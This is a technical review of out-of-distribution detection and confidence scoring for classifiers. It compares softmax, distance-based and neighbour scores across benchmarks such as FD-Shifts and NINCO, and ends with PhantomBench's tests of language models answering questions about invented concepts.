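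Card and colleagues also avoided the problem of unequal scales by comparing two credibility scores. One was based on distance, and the other on softmax confidence, with the negative of a label's probability as its nonconformity. They trained both kinds of network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and tested them on handwritten digits. Both scores were low for the vast majority of digits, and the distance-based score was closer to zero. When they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on Tiny Images, which also contains small photographs, the two scores had much the same distribution.

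The largest difference was on Covertype, a table of data about forest land. Card and colleagues left one of its seven types of tree cover out of training and used it as the unfamiliar class. Its average credibility was 0.9 with softmax and 0.2 with distance. Both networks labelled nearly all of the unfamiliar cases "Spruce/Fir", but the softmax network gave them higher credibility as examples of that type than most genuine ones. A softmax network's confidence rises as an input moves away from the boundary between two classes, even if the input also moves away from all the training examples. If credibility is spread about evenly on ordinary inputs, as Card and colleagues say, these averages correspond to an OOD AUROC of about 0.1 for softmax and 0.8 for distance.

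These results don't isolate the effect of distance, because the two networks were also trained differently. With the change, accuracy was practically the same on eight of nine datasets and fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on Covertype.

A picture of wide-legged trousers, which are rare in the training data, illustrates what a distance-based score measures. The network labelled the picture correctly and its nearest neighbours were all trousers, but their weights were low. Card and colleagues think a user should be sceptical of such a prediction. The low score would count as a mistake in a test for errors, but it correctly indicates that the prediction has little support in the training data.

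### Distance without labels

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the neighbours' labels. They score a new image by its distance to its *k*-th nearest training image, measured in the network's last hidden layer, and treat the image as unfamiliar if that distance is large.

The method works well only if every representation is first scaled to the same length. Ordinary images tend to have longer representations than unfamiliar ones, so the representations of two ordinary images can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. In one test, scaling reduced FPR95 by 61 percentage points. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as ordinary when 95% of ordinary images are accepted.

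Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on five other image collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 57.7% and an OOD AUROC of 0.91, compared with 29.2% and 0.95 for neighbour distance. With contrastive training, which teaches a network to place images of the same class close together, neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 11.1% and an AUROC of 0.98. For the same network, FPR95 rose to 38.8% on CIFAR-100, because its new classes look more like those of CIFAR-10.

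The results were less consistent on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the OOD AUROC for four collections of unfamiliar images. The first two columns of results come from the same network.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Neighbour distance | Neighbour distance after contrastive training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
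| SUN (scenes) | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.798 | 0.741 | 0.847 |
| Textures | 0.796 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.844 | 0.909 |

With ordinary training, neighbour distance has a better average than softmax confidence only because of the textures. Without them, distance averages 0.800 and softmax 0.828. Softmax does better on scenes and distance does much better on textures, so the choice of test images can change which score looks better. Results with contrastive training are much better, but those experiments changed the network as well as the score. How well distance works thus depends heavily on where the network places unfamiliar images.

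### The argument that scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that changing the formula cannot solve this problem, because training does not require a classifier to learn what sets unfamiliar images apart. Scores based on representations measure whether the network's representation of an image is unusual, while scores based on logits measure whether its choice of label is uncertain. Neither property is the same as coming from a different source, and Li and colleagues built experiments around cases where these properties do not coincide.

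In the simplest experiment, they trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because its training hadn't required it to tell them apart. They scored the images by Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the training images vary in each direction. The OOD AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Neighbour distance computed from the same layer would probably do little better, because the dogs lie among the cats.

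Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, to find out how often representations lack the information needed to separate ordinary from unfamiliar images. The oracle learns from examples of both, which a real detector doesn't have. It receives only the representations from the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet. They reason that if even the oracle confuses the two groups, no score computed from those representations can separate them. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the oracle made clear errors with all four networks in the main experiment.

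Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, which is slightly too strong. The oracle can only divide the representations with a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate groups that the oracle can't. The result also covers only the last hidden layer, whereas DkNN searches every layer. An early layer may still hold differences between cats and dogs that later layers discard, but the experiments don't show whether DkNN can use them.

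A second experiment shows that detectors often fail to use information in the representations. Li and colleagues reduced the representations to between 32 and 256 combined features, choosing the number that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC on a given collection of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, because the discarded features had been adding irrelevant variation to the distance. But the choice relied on the unfamiliar images and did not carry over to other collections. Features chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that collection but worsened it on textures and iNaturalist. This result is consistent with the proof by Fang and colleagues that no detector works for every unfamiliar source.

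### Uncertain familiar images and confident unfamiliar ones

Scores based on logits miss some unfamiliar images and wrongly flag some familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and the network's uncertainty is high, even though the photographs come from the same source as the training images. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the scores' AUROC fell to around 0.6.

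Networks can also make the opposite error and label an unfamiliar image confidently. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks with great confidence. Its confidence on dogs was so similar to its confidence on real trucks that no threshold could have separated them. Networks trained on ImageNet had the same problem with pictures of striped textures, on which all the tested logit scores performed at about chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, the average FPR95 of softmax confidence was 66.5%. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so softmax confidence is somewhat informative, but two thirds of the unfamiliar images still passed the threshold.

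Li and colleagues found a similar result with text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training sentences came from many genres, and the unfamiliar ones came from image captions. With softmax confidence, FPR95 was 95.6%, no better than random.

### Remedies that Li and colleagues tried

**Combining scores.** Adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence helped some networks detect textures, but it did not consistently improve detection on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When an unfamiliar image has the same representation as a familiar one, its logits are also the same, so both scores fail.

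An ensemble, which is a group of separately trained networks, can disagree about an unfamiliar image even if each network is confident. Bayesian methods also measure uncertainty about the network itself, using a probability distribution over its parameters. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates, although unfamiliar images can still appear. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, uncertainty about the layer's parameters fell and its detection of unfamiliar images got worse, until it detected them about as well as a single ordinary network. The experiment is less conclusive for ensembles of whole networks, because a single final layer has few parameters and ordinary data can determine them all. Larger networks can agree wherever there is training data and still disagree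 elsewhere.

Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of unfamiliar images, with the target of spreading its probability evenly over the labels. With a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection of most collections of images from new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary classes under covariate shift by more than 10%, because the network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of images.

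Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines and to label everything else "other", using cups and skyscrapers as training examples of "other". The network correctly labeled bottles and cans "other", since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

**Modelling the images.** A generative model estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. This seems closer to the right question, but a low probability can have harmless causes. In an example from the paper, the training data contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only ten of cat. Each dog breed is therefore 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds would assign an ordinary dog a much lower probability than an ordinary cat. In one experiment, fitting a statistical model less closely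 to ImageNet's representations steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

**Larger networks and more data.** Among 54 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images, but progress was slow on ImageNet-OOD. In a separate comparison of 12 networks, the oracle's error was still above 5% even with the largest, which was trained on images from across the internet. Some networks did much better than their accuracy would predict because, before learning ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they had trained on a larger version of ImageNet from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. The test images were therefore new only to the final classifier. To measure the effect of missing support, a tester has to check all of a network's training data, including the data from its earliest stage.

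### Judging the same cases by errors

One could reply to Li and colleagues that the source of an image doesn't matter, because users want a score that catches the model's errors. Judging scores this way changes the verdict on some of their cases but not others.

| Case | Output | Score | Verdict when errors are what matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs labelled as cats | Always wrong | About the same as for familiar images | Failure |
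| Dogs labelled as trucks | Always wrong | High | Failure |
| ImageNet photographs of several objects | Sometimes wrong | Often low | Failure only where the label is right |
| Sentence pairs from image captions | Sometimes wrong | As high as for familiar text | Failure only where the label is wrong |

The reply is strongest for covariate shift. BART's three labels still apply to sentences from image captions, so a high score is appropriate whenever BART labels a pair correctly. Detecting that the sentences come from captions would not help someone who only wants correct labels. The low scores on photographs of several objects may also be justified where the network picked an object other than the one in the official label. Li and colleagues accept part of this, writing that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images or a new hospital's scanner well than one that flags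 them.

The reply doesn't work for new classes, because each undetected dog is also an undetected error. The cases that most strongly support Li and colleagues' argument are therefore failures by either standard.

A score designed only to catch errors can also assign the highest value to lucky guesses, which have no support. The wide-legged trousers are a milder case because there was a little relevant training data.

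Whatever their aim, a tester who can collect a few hundred images of a likely unfamiliar kind can build an oracle by training a simple classifier to separate the representations of these images from those of ordinary images. If the classifier succeeds on images held back from its training, the representations contain usable information, and a better score may help. If it fails, the tester should look at earlier layers or use a different network before trying more score formulas.

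### Grading images by their support

All of these tests divide images into familiar and unfamiliar, but support is a matter of degree. A score can pass a two-way test and still fail on the cases in between. Suppose 100 images lie close to the training data, 100 at a middle distance and 100 far away. If a score is 0.9 for the close and middle images and 0.2 for the far ones, it separates close from far perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its AUROC for close against middle images is 0.5, so it can't be used to detect a moderate loss of support.

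A simple way to vary the difficulty of a test is to use several unfamiliar collections that differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, did this for a classifier that outputs an amount of evidence for each label and reduces it where training images are sparse. For a CIFAR-10 network, the total evidence had an OOD AUROC of 0.951 on house numbers and 0.891 on CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those of CIFAR-10. Ordering the collections by resemblance is a matter of judgement, and each collection contains both easy and hard images.

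Another test corrupts ordinary images by increasing amounts. Mohammed and colleagues used 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the classifier's confidence separated corrupted images from clean ones. This measure averages the share of flags that are right as the threshold is lowered to catch more corrupted images. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, a random score gets about 50%. At the second level of severity, GEM-FI got 59.4%, compared with 63.2% for an earlier method it builds on. Detection generally became easier as the corruption grew. The researchers explain that mild corruption often leaves the class easy to recognize, so confidence need not drop.

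Severity of corruption is therefore a poor measure of how little the training data supports an image, because it only describes what the tester did to the image. Rotation angle has the same limitation. Papernot and McDaniel used a single angle, and testing many would show where accuracy and credibility begin to fall. But a larger angle does not always mean less support, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a well-supported 9.

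A more direct test measures support for each image separately:

1. Choose a representation and compute each test image's distance to its *k*-th nearest training image.
2. Sort the test images by this distance and divide them into groups of equal size.
3. Report the average score and the accuracy in each group.
4. Check whether the score falls from one group to the next, including among images with correct labels.

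The last step distinguishes how much training data supports an output from whether the output is correct. If the score falls only because accuracy falls, it may detect errors without measuring that support.

The appendix to *GEM-FI* includes diagnostics relating the model's behaviour to the level of support. Mohammed and colleagues caution that the model's internal signal for unfamiliarity, which they call energy, is not a calibrated measure of support. It may track the distance to the nearest training images for one dataset or architecture but not another, and the design does not guarantee that the model's evidence falls as that distance grows.

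The result of such a test depends on the representation used to measure distance. If the score is based on neighbour distance, as in the method of Sun and colleagues, and the tester sorts images into groups by that same distance, the score will fall from group to group by construction. A shared representation can also hide failures. In the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, dogs lie among the cats, so the test would place most dogs in the best-supported groups and count their high scores as correct. Measuring distance in another network, trained to tell dogs from cats, would place the dogs farther from the training images and expose the failure.

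## Benchmarks that compare scores across many kinds of shift

The experiments described so far each tested a few scores on a few image collections, and which score worked best often depended on the collection. Benchmarks run many scores through the same tests, which makes it easier to tell whether a score works in general or only on the images its developers chose.

### Calibration under graded corruption

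In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and altered the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could measure calibration on each of the 80 altered versions. They compared softmax confidence with temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, several Bayesian methods and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceed.

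| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration declined for every method as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling still improved on plain softmax, but ensembles were far better calibrated on the most heavily corrupted data. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no benefit under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from size alone.

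Temperature scaling worsened calibration in another test, where the network predicted clicks on advertisements and the researchers replaced some of the input categories at random. It raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

For completely unfamiliar inputs, Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared how confident the methods were. Most methods trained on handwritten digits confidently labeled NotMNIST letters as digits. In a harder test, networks trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mixture that included DNA from 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but less than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

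The study covered only methods that produce class probabilities. It left out distance-based detectors because they rely on different assumptions and some need examples of unfamiliar data.

### Three pitfalls in earlier evaluations

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare both kinds of method. They had found that misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification all try to catch a classifier's errors before they do damage, but that each field measures success differently. They describe three pitfalls.

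**Separate fields use incompatible measures.** Log loss and the Brier score need class probabilities, so they can't evaluate distance scores. Failure AUROC works with any score but doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy, which matters because some methods change the classifier. ConfidNet is an extra network trained to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. On CIFAR-100, it had a better failure AUROC than softmax confidence averaged over dropout runs, at 0.889 against 0.875. But the dropout classifier was more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%. AURC, the average error rate among accepted outputs over all thresholds, reflects both differences and was better for dropout, at 0.067 against 0.073.

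Most tests leave out most causes of error. Researchers in three of the fields tested almost entirely on ordinary images, and OOD researchers tested only on new classes. Hardly anyone had tested confidence scores on new hospitals, new camera locations or unfamiliar breeds of a known animal.

Researchers usually present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's errors, but they test whether it detects inputs from another source (the outlier label) rather than wrong outputs (the failure label). Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to protect, but otherwise recommend the failure label.

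### What FD-Shifts compares

| Training images | Covariate shift | New-class shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 kinds of corruption at five levels | CIFAR-100, house numbers, TinyImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | The same corruptions; unseen classes within 19 broad groups | CIFAR-10, house numbers, TinyImageNet |
| SVHN (house numbers) | None | Four digits left out of training; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
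| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New camera locations | 40% of the classes left out of training |
| Camelyon (tissue samples) | New hospital | None |
| BREEDS (13 broad groups from ImageNet) | Unseen classes within the groups | None |

The scores include softmax confidence, the largest logit and predictive entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the labels. Each also has a version averaged over 50 dropout runs. ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a confidence output proposed by DeVries and Taylor need special training. DeepGamblers trains a network to hold back part of a bet when its prediction is uncertain. Jaeger and colleagues used convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They tested Mahalanobis distance only on the ViT. FD-Shifts doesn't include conformal credibility, so it provides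 no direct evidence about Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

### The softmax result

No published method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. On ordinary images and under covariate shift, softmax confidence, either from a single run or averaged over dropout runs, was the best score or close to the best. The next table compares softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance for the ViT trained on CIFAR-100, using AURC, where lower is better.

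| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unseen classes within known groups | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The other datasets show a similar contrast. Among nine scores for the ViT, Mahalanobis distance ranked first on seven of eleven new-class tests but last on five of the six ordinary test sets. A developer who saw only the new-class results would choose it and then miss many of the classifier's errors on ordinary inputs.

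AURC values for different rows can't be compared directly, because the best possible AURC depends on how many outputs are correct. The house-number test contains so many unfamiliar images that only 24% of the outputs are correct, and even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.416. Softmax confidence is therefore closer to perfect there than its AURC of 0.456 suggests.

The "best overall" result covers two versions of softmax confidence, and neither is reliably better than the other. For the ViT on tissue from a new hospital, averaging over dropout runs worsened the AURC from 0.063 to 0.304, mainly because accuracy fell from 83% to 61%. When the classifier was a convolutional network, ConfidNet beat both versions on this tissue. Softmax confidence came out best overall because it did reasonably well nearly everywhere, while the specially trained methods did badly on datasets their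 developers had not used.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can lower the measured performance of softmax confidence. With the usual 32-bit numbers, the ViT's confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was often so close to 1 that it rounded to exactly 1, so many outputs tied. With 64-bit numbers, failure AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.949. A new method could therefore seem to beat softmax confidence only because researchers stored the softmax scores with too few digits.

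### Leaving out ordinary errors

When FD-Shifts tests how well confidence scores detect new classes, it leaves out the in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong. The usual OOD test treats these images as inputs to accept, so it penalizes a score for being low on them. Counting them as failures would fix that, but the result would then mix how well the score detects new classes with how well it detects ordinary mistakes.

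To see what each choice does, suppose a test has 100 new-class images and 100 ordinary ones, and the classifier gets 80 of the ordinary ones right. Scores A and B are both 0.9 for the ordinary images it gets right and 0.6 for the new-class images. For the 20 ordinary images it gets wrong, A is 0.5 and B is 0.95.

| Treatment of the 20 ordinary errors | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
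| Inputs to accept, as in the usual OOD test | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Left out, as in FD-Shifts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failures to catch | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The usual test ranks B higher, even though B is most confident where the classifier is wrong. Leaving out the classifier's errors removes this false advantage but hides B's defect. FD-Shifts would reveal the defect in its separate test on ordinary images. Li, Sha and colleagues measured how a score performs when both kinds of failure occur in one stream, which FD-Shifts doesn't show.

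The choice greatly changed the rankings of real scores. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on new classes from CIFAR-10, leaving out ordinary errors moved softmax confidence from seventh to second among 12 scores. On the wildlife images, the DeepGamblers score fell from first to eighth. These comparisons are with the usual OOD test, so they don't show how the rankings would change if ordinary errors counted as failures.

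### The same benchmark with another metric

Traub and colleagues compared AURC with AUGRC on six datasets from FD-Shifts. On ordinary test images alone, the top three of their 13 scores differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets. The rankings under both metrics were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the differences.

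Some scores moved far in the rankings even when the trained models stayed the same. The DeepGamblers score rose from eighth to third place on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and softmax confidence rose from fourth to second on wildlife images from new locations.

The main finding, that no score consistently beat softmax confidence, also held under the new metric. However, softmax confidence came twelfth of 13 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images under both metrics, so a team with one well-defined use could often find something better. But the score it chooses may do worse than softmax confidence after a shift. On tissue images from familiar hospitals, DeepGamblers had an AUGRC of 0.003, compared with 0.008 for softmax confidence (lower is better). On images from the new hospital, it had 0.124, compared with 0.091.

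### A comparison from 2026

*ShiftGuard*, from November 2026, tests whether adding a distance score to softmax confidence improves error detection. The classifier was a convolutional network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The distance score measures how far an image's representation is from the average for its predicted class. A simple statistical model, fitted on 1,000 labelled images, combined this distance with softmax confidence and entropy.

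| Score | Failure AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, mostly among the outputs with the highest scores. With 250 labelled images for setting the threshold, softmax confidence and entropy could each be used to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% while the model answered about 71% of test images. Neither distance alone nor the combination could be used to guarantee 5% at any threshold tested.

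This result agrees with FD-Shifts on ordinary images. Despite its name, the study tested no shifted images, so it neither confirms nor overturns the FD-Shifts result under shift. It also used a single training run and a very simple distance that ignores correlations between features.

### Test sets that contain familiar classes

All of these comparisons rely on the assumption that the "unfamiliar" images are unfamiliar to the classifier. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested this assumption for 12 datasets that researchers use with classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The study checked 400 random images from each dataset for objects belonging to any of those classes.

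| Collection | Share of images with a familiar object |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class names. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases the picture happens to contain a familiar object, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

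When an image meant to be unfamiliar also contains a familiar object, the test penalizes a classifier for recognizing that object. For example, a ViT confidently recognized oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox, which counted as a failure to detect an unfamiliar image. An older network labeled the same photograph a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection.

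If a share *q* of the test images contain familiar objects, the measured false-positive rate is

measured rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

where *a* is the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts and *f* is its rate on the truly unfamiliar ones. Suppose *q* is 0.4. A good detector that accepts 90% of the contaminated images and 20% of the unfamiliar ones has a measured rate of 48%. A worse one that accepts 50% and 30% has a measured rate of 38%, so the test puts them in the wrong order. On Species, a perfect detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images would still have a measured rate of about 54%.

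Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images and measured FPR95 again for a ViT. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The drop was therefore about seven points larger for Mahalanobis distance on both collections. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained familiar objects.

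Sun and colleagues used Places and Textures in their ImageNet experiments, so contamination may also have distorted their comparison of neighbour distance with softmax confidence.

Two cleaner collections are now available, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO and inspected each of its 5,879 images, which span 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD is also manually curated and has 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Li and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to argue that detectors measure the wrong thing.

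### Near classes, far classes and blank images

Even with clean images, the result depends on which new classes the tester picks. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance on a ViT had the best average, but its results varied widely between classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which the network classified as bagels. An average over 64 classes hides such failures, and the same detector would score very differently on a benchmark with more or fewer lookalikes.

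The mix of easy and hard classes can also determine which score performs best. On a ViT, the largest logit had a better average than softmax confidence only because it did better on the easier classes, and the two were about equal on the hardest ones. Neighbour distance did much worse than softmax confidence on the same network, even though it did better than softmax confidence in most tests by Sun and colleagues.

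Some detectors fail even on images that look nothing like the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a detector as failing a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images of that kind. Three scores based on representations, including Mahalanobis distance, each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one network, ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image, which a blocked or broken camera can produce, while softmax confidence accepted none.

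The choice of test images can also favor some scores over others. ImageNet-O consists of images selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, labeled them confidently. Softmax confidence from that network is bound to do badly on them, so a rival score may look better than it would on images chosen without using softmax outputs.

### Tuning on the final test

Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the layer to measure. If researchers choose them using the same unfamiliar images that appear in the final test, they have tuned the detector to that test. Chance alone inflates such results a little. If 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01, the best measured value will average about 0.82.

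Fitting the detector to one kind of image can do much more harm, as happened when Li and colleagues chose features to suit ImageNet-OOD. Jaeger and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings on 1,000 ordinary images per dataset, none of them unfamiliar. This prevents tuning to the unfamiliar images used in the test, but it may leave some detectors without information they need to work well.

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that improvement on most of the new classes is more convincing than a better average, because a method tuned to a narrow set of images can raise the average by doing very well on a few classes.

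### Classes that appeared in pretraining

A network may have learned a class during pretraining even if the class is missing from its classifier's labels, as Li and colleagues suspected in their results on ImageNet-OOD. FD-Shifts has the same problem with its ViT, which was pretrained on ImageNet. BREEDS takes its images from ImageNet, so its "unseen" classes were absent only from the ViT's fine-tuning data. The convolutional networks are a fairer test of missing support on BREEDS.

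Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, generally improved detection on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in the gain between NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K and those that don't. The gain therefore seems to come more from better general representations than from having seen those particular classes during pretraining.

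Earlier exposure may still matter for ImageNet-OOD, because its images come from ImageNet-21K and a network trained on that dataset may have already seen them. Only one of NINCO's 64 classes uses images from ImageNet-21K, so for the other classes the network may have seen only different images of the same kinds of object.

Pretraining on a class does not guarantee that a detector will flag it either. "Fur seal" is a class in the larger collection, and a ViT trained to name those classes labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals correctly. The best detector on NINCO also used a ViT pretrained on that collection, yet it accepted nearly all of the fur seals as in-distribution. This is an awkward case for a test of missing support, because the network had relevant training data but its final labels did not include the correct one.

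Detection also depends on the kind of pretraining. Some networks pretrained on pairs of images and captions were among the most accurate in the comparison but detected new classes surprisingly poorly.

### What a benchmark should report

Each of the problems above came from a choice that readers could have judged for themselves if the benchmark had stated it.

| Choice to report | What can go wrong otherwise |
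| --- | --- |
| Whether the score should catch errors or foreign inputs | A test rewards high scores on ordinary mistakes |
| How the test treats ordinary errors under new-class shift | A score that is highest on wrong answers looks perfect |
| Accuracy, the metric and the share of unfamiliar inputs | A better classifier loses to one with easier errors, or readers compare AURC values that have different lower limits |
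| Results for every type of shift | A method that wins on familiar hospitals fails at a new one |
| Results for every new class, with blank images listed separately | A good average hides a class that the detector almost never catches |
| How the testers selected the unfamiliar images, and who checked them for familiar objects | Correct recognition counts as a failure, or the selection handicaps one score |
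| Which data the researchers used to choose settings | The detector fits the test images and fails on others |
| Every collection used in training, including pretraining | The "unfamiliar" images are ones the network has seen |
| The number of training runs and the numerical precision | A lucky run or a rounding error decides the ranking |

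## Asking language models about things that do not exist

A tester who gives pictures of clothing to a digit classifier knows that the training data contained no clothing. With a language model, a tester can rarely show that a particular village, disease or book is absent from the training data, because developers train these models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and often keep the text secret. Even a question that looks obscure may have its answer in several training documents.

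Testers can ask a language model about things that do not exist. If nobody ever held a certain conference, the training text can't contain its date, so any date the model gives is unsupported. The tester needs no answer key, because the right response is always to abstain, for example by saying that the conference doesn't seem to exist.

### How PhantomBench invents concepts

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests language models with questions about 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places.

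A program invents terms by splitting real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joining the pieces, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with invented ones, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Other terms combine existing words in new ways, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". The program invents names by attaching rarer words to a common pattern from the same category, so "Battle for" and "Wagner" become "Battle for Wagner".

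Some of the candidates turned out to be real. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four styles of capitalization, in Dolma, a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books and code. They discarded 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates because the exact phrase appeared at least once. They also limited each name pattern to 20 uses, which left 62,411 candidates.

Two people rated samples of the invented concepts alongside rare real ones. They found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the real terms, but the invented names less specific than real names, with average ratings of 2.6 and 3.6 out of 5.

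The test asks four main kinds of question: whether the concept exists, what it means, and which date and which place are associated with it. The last three presuppose that the concept is real. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each response abstains. A response counts as abstaining if, for example, it expresses doubt, asks for more context or suggests that the user meant something else. Four people also labelled 120 responses, and Gemini's labels agreed with the group's at least as well as those of the individual members did.

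### How often models answered anyway

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the full set of concepts. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of the six answered without abstaining. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
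| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

Gemma 3 accounts for much of the average. The other models gave unsupported answers to 10.2% of existence questions and 22.8% of meaning questions. But all six models did worse on meaning questions than on existence questions, so a model that rejects a concept when asked whether it exists may still define it when a question presupposes that it does. Some of the definitions may be reasonable guesses based on the parts of a term. The judge counts such a guess as an abstention only if the model makes clear that it is guessing.

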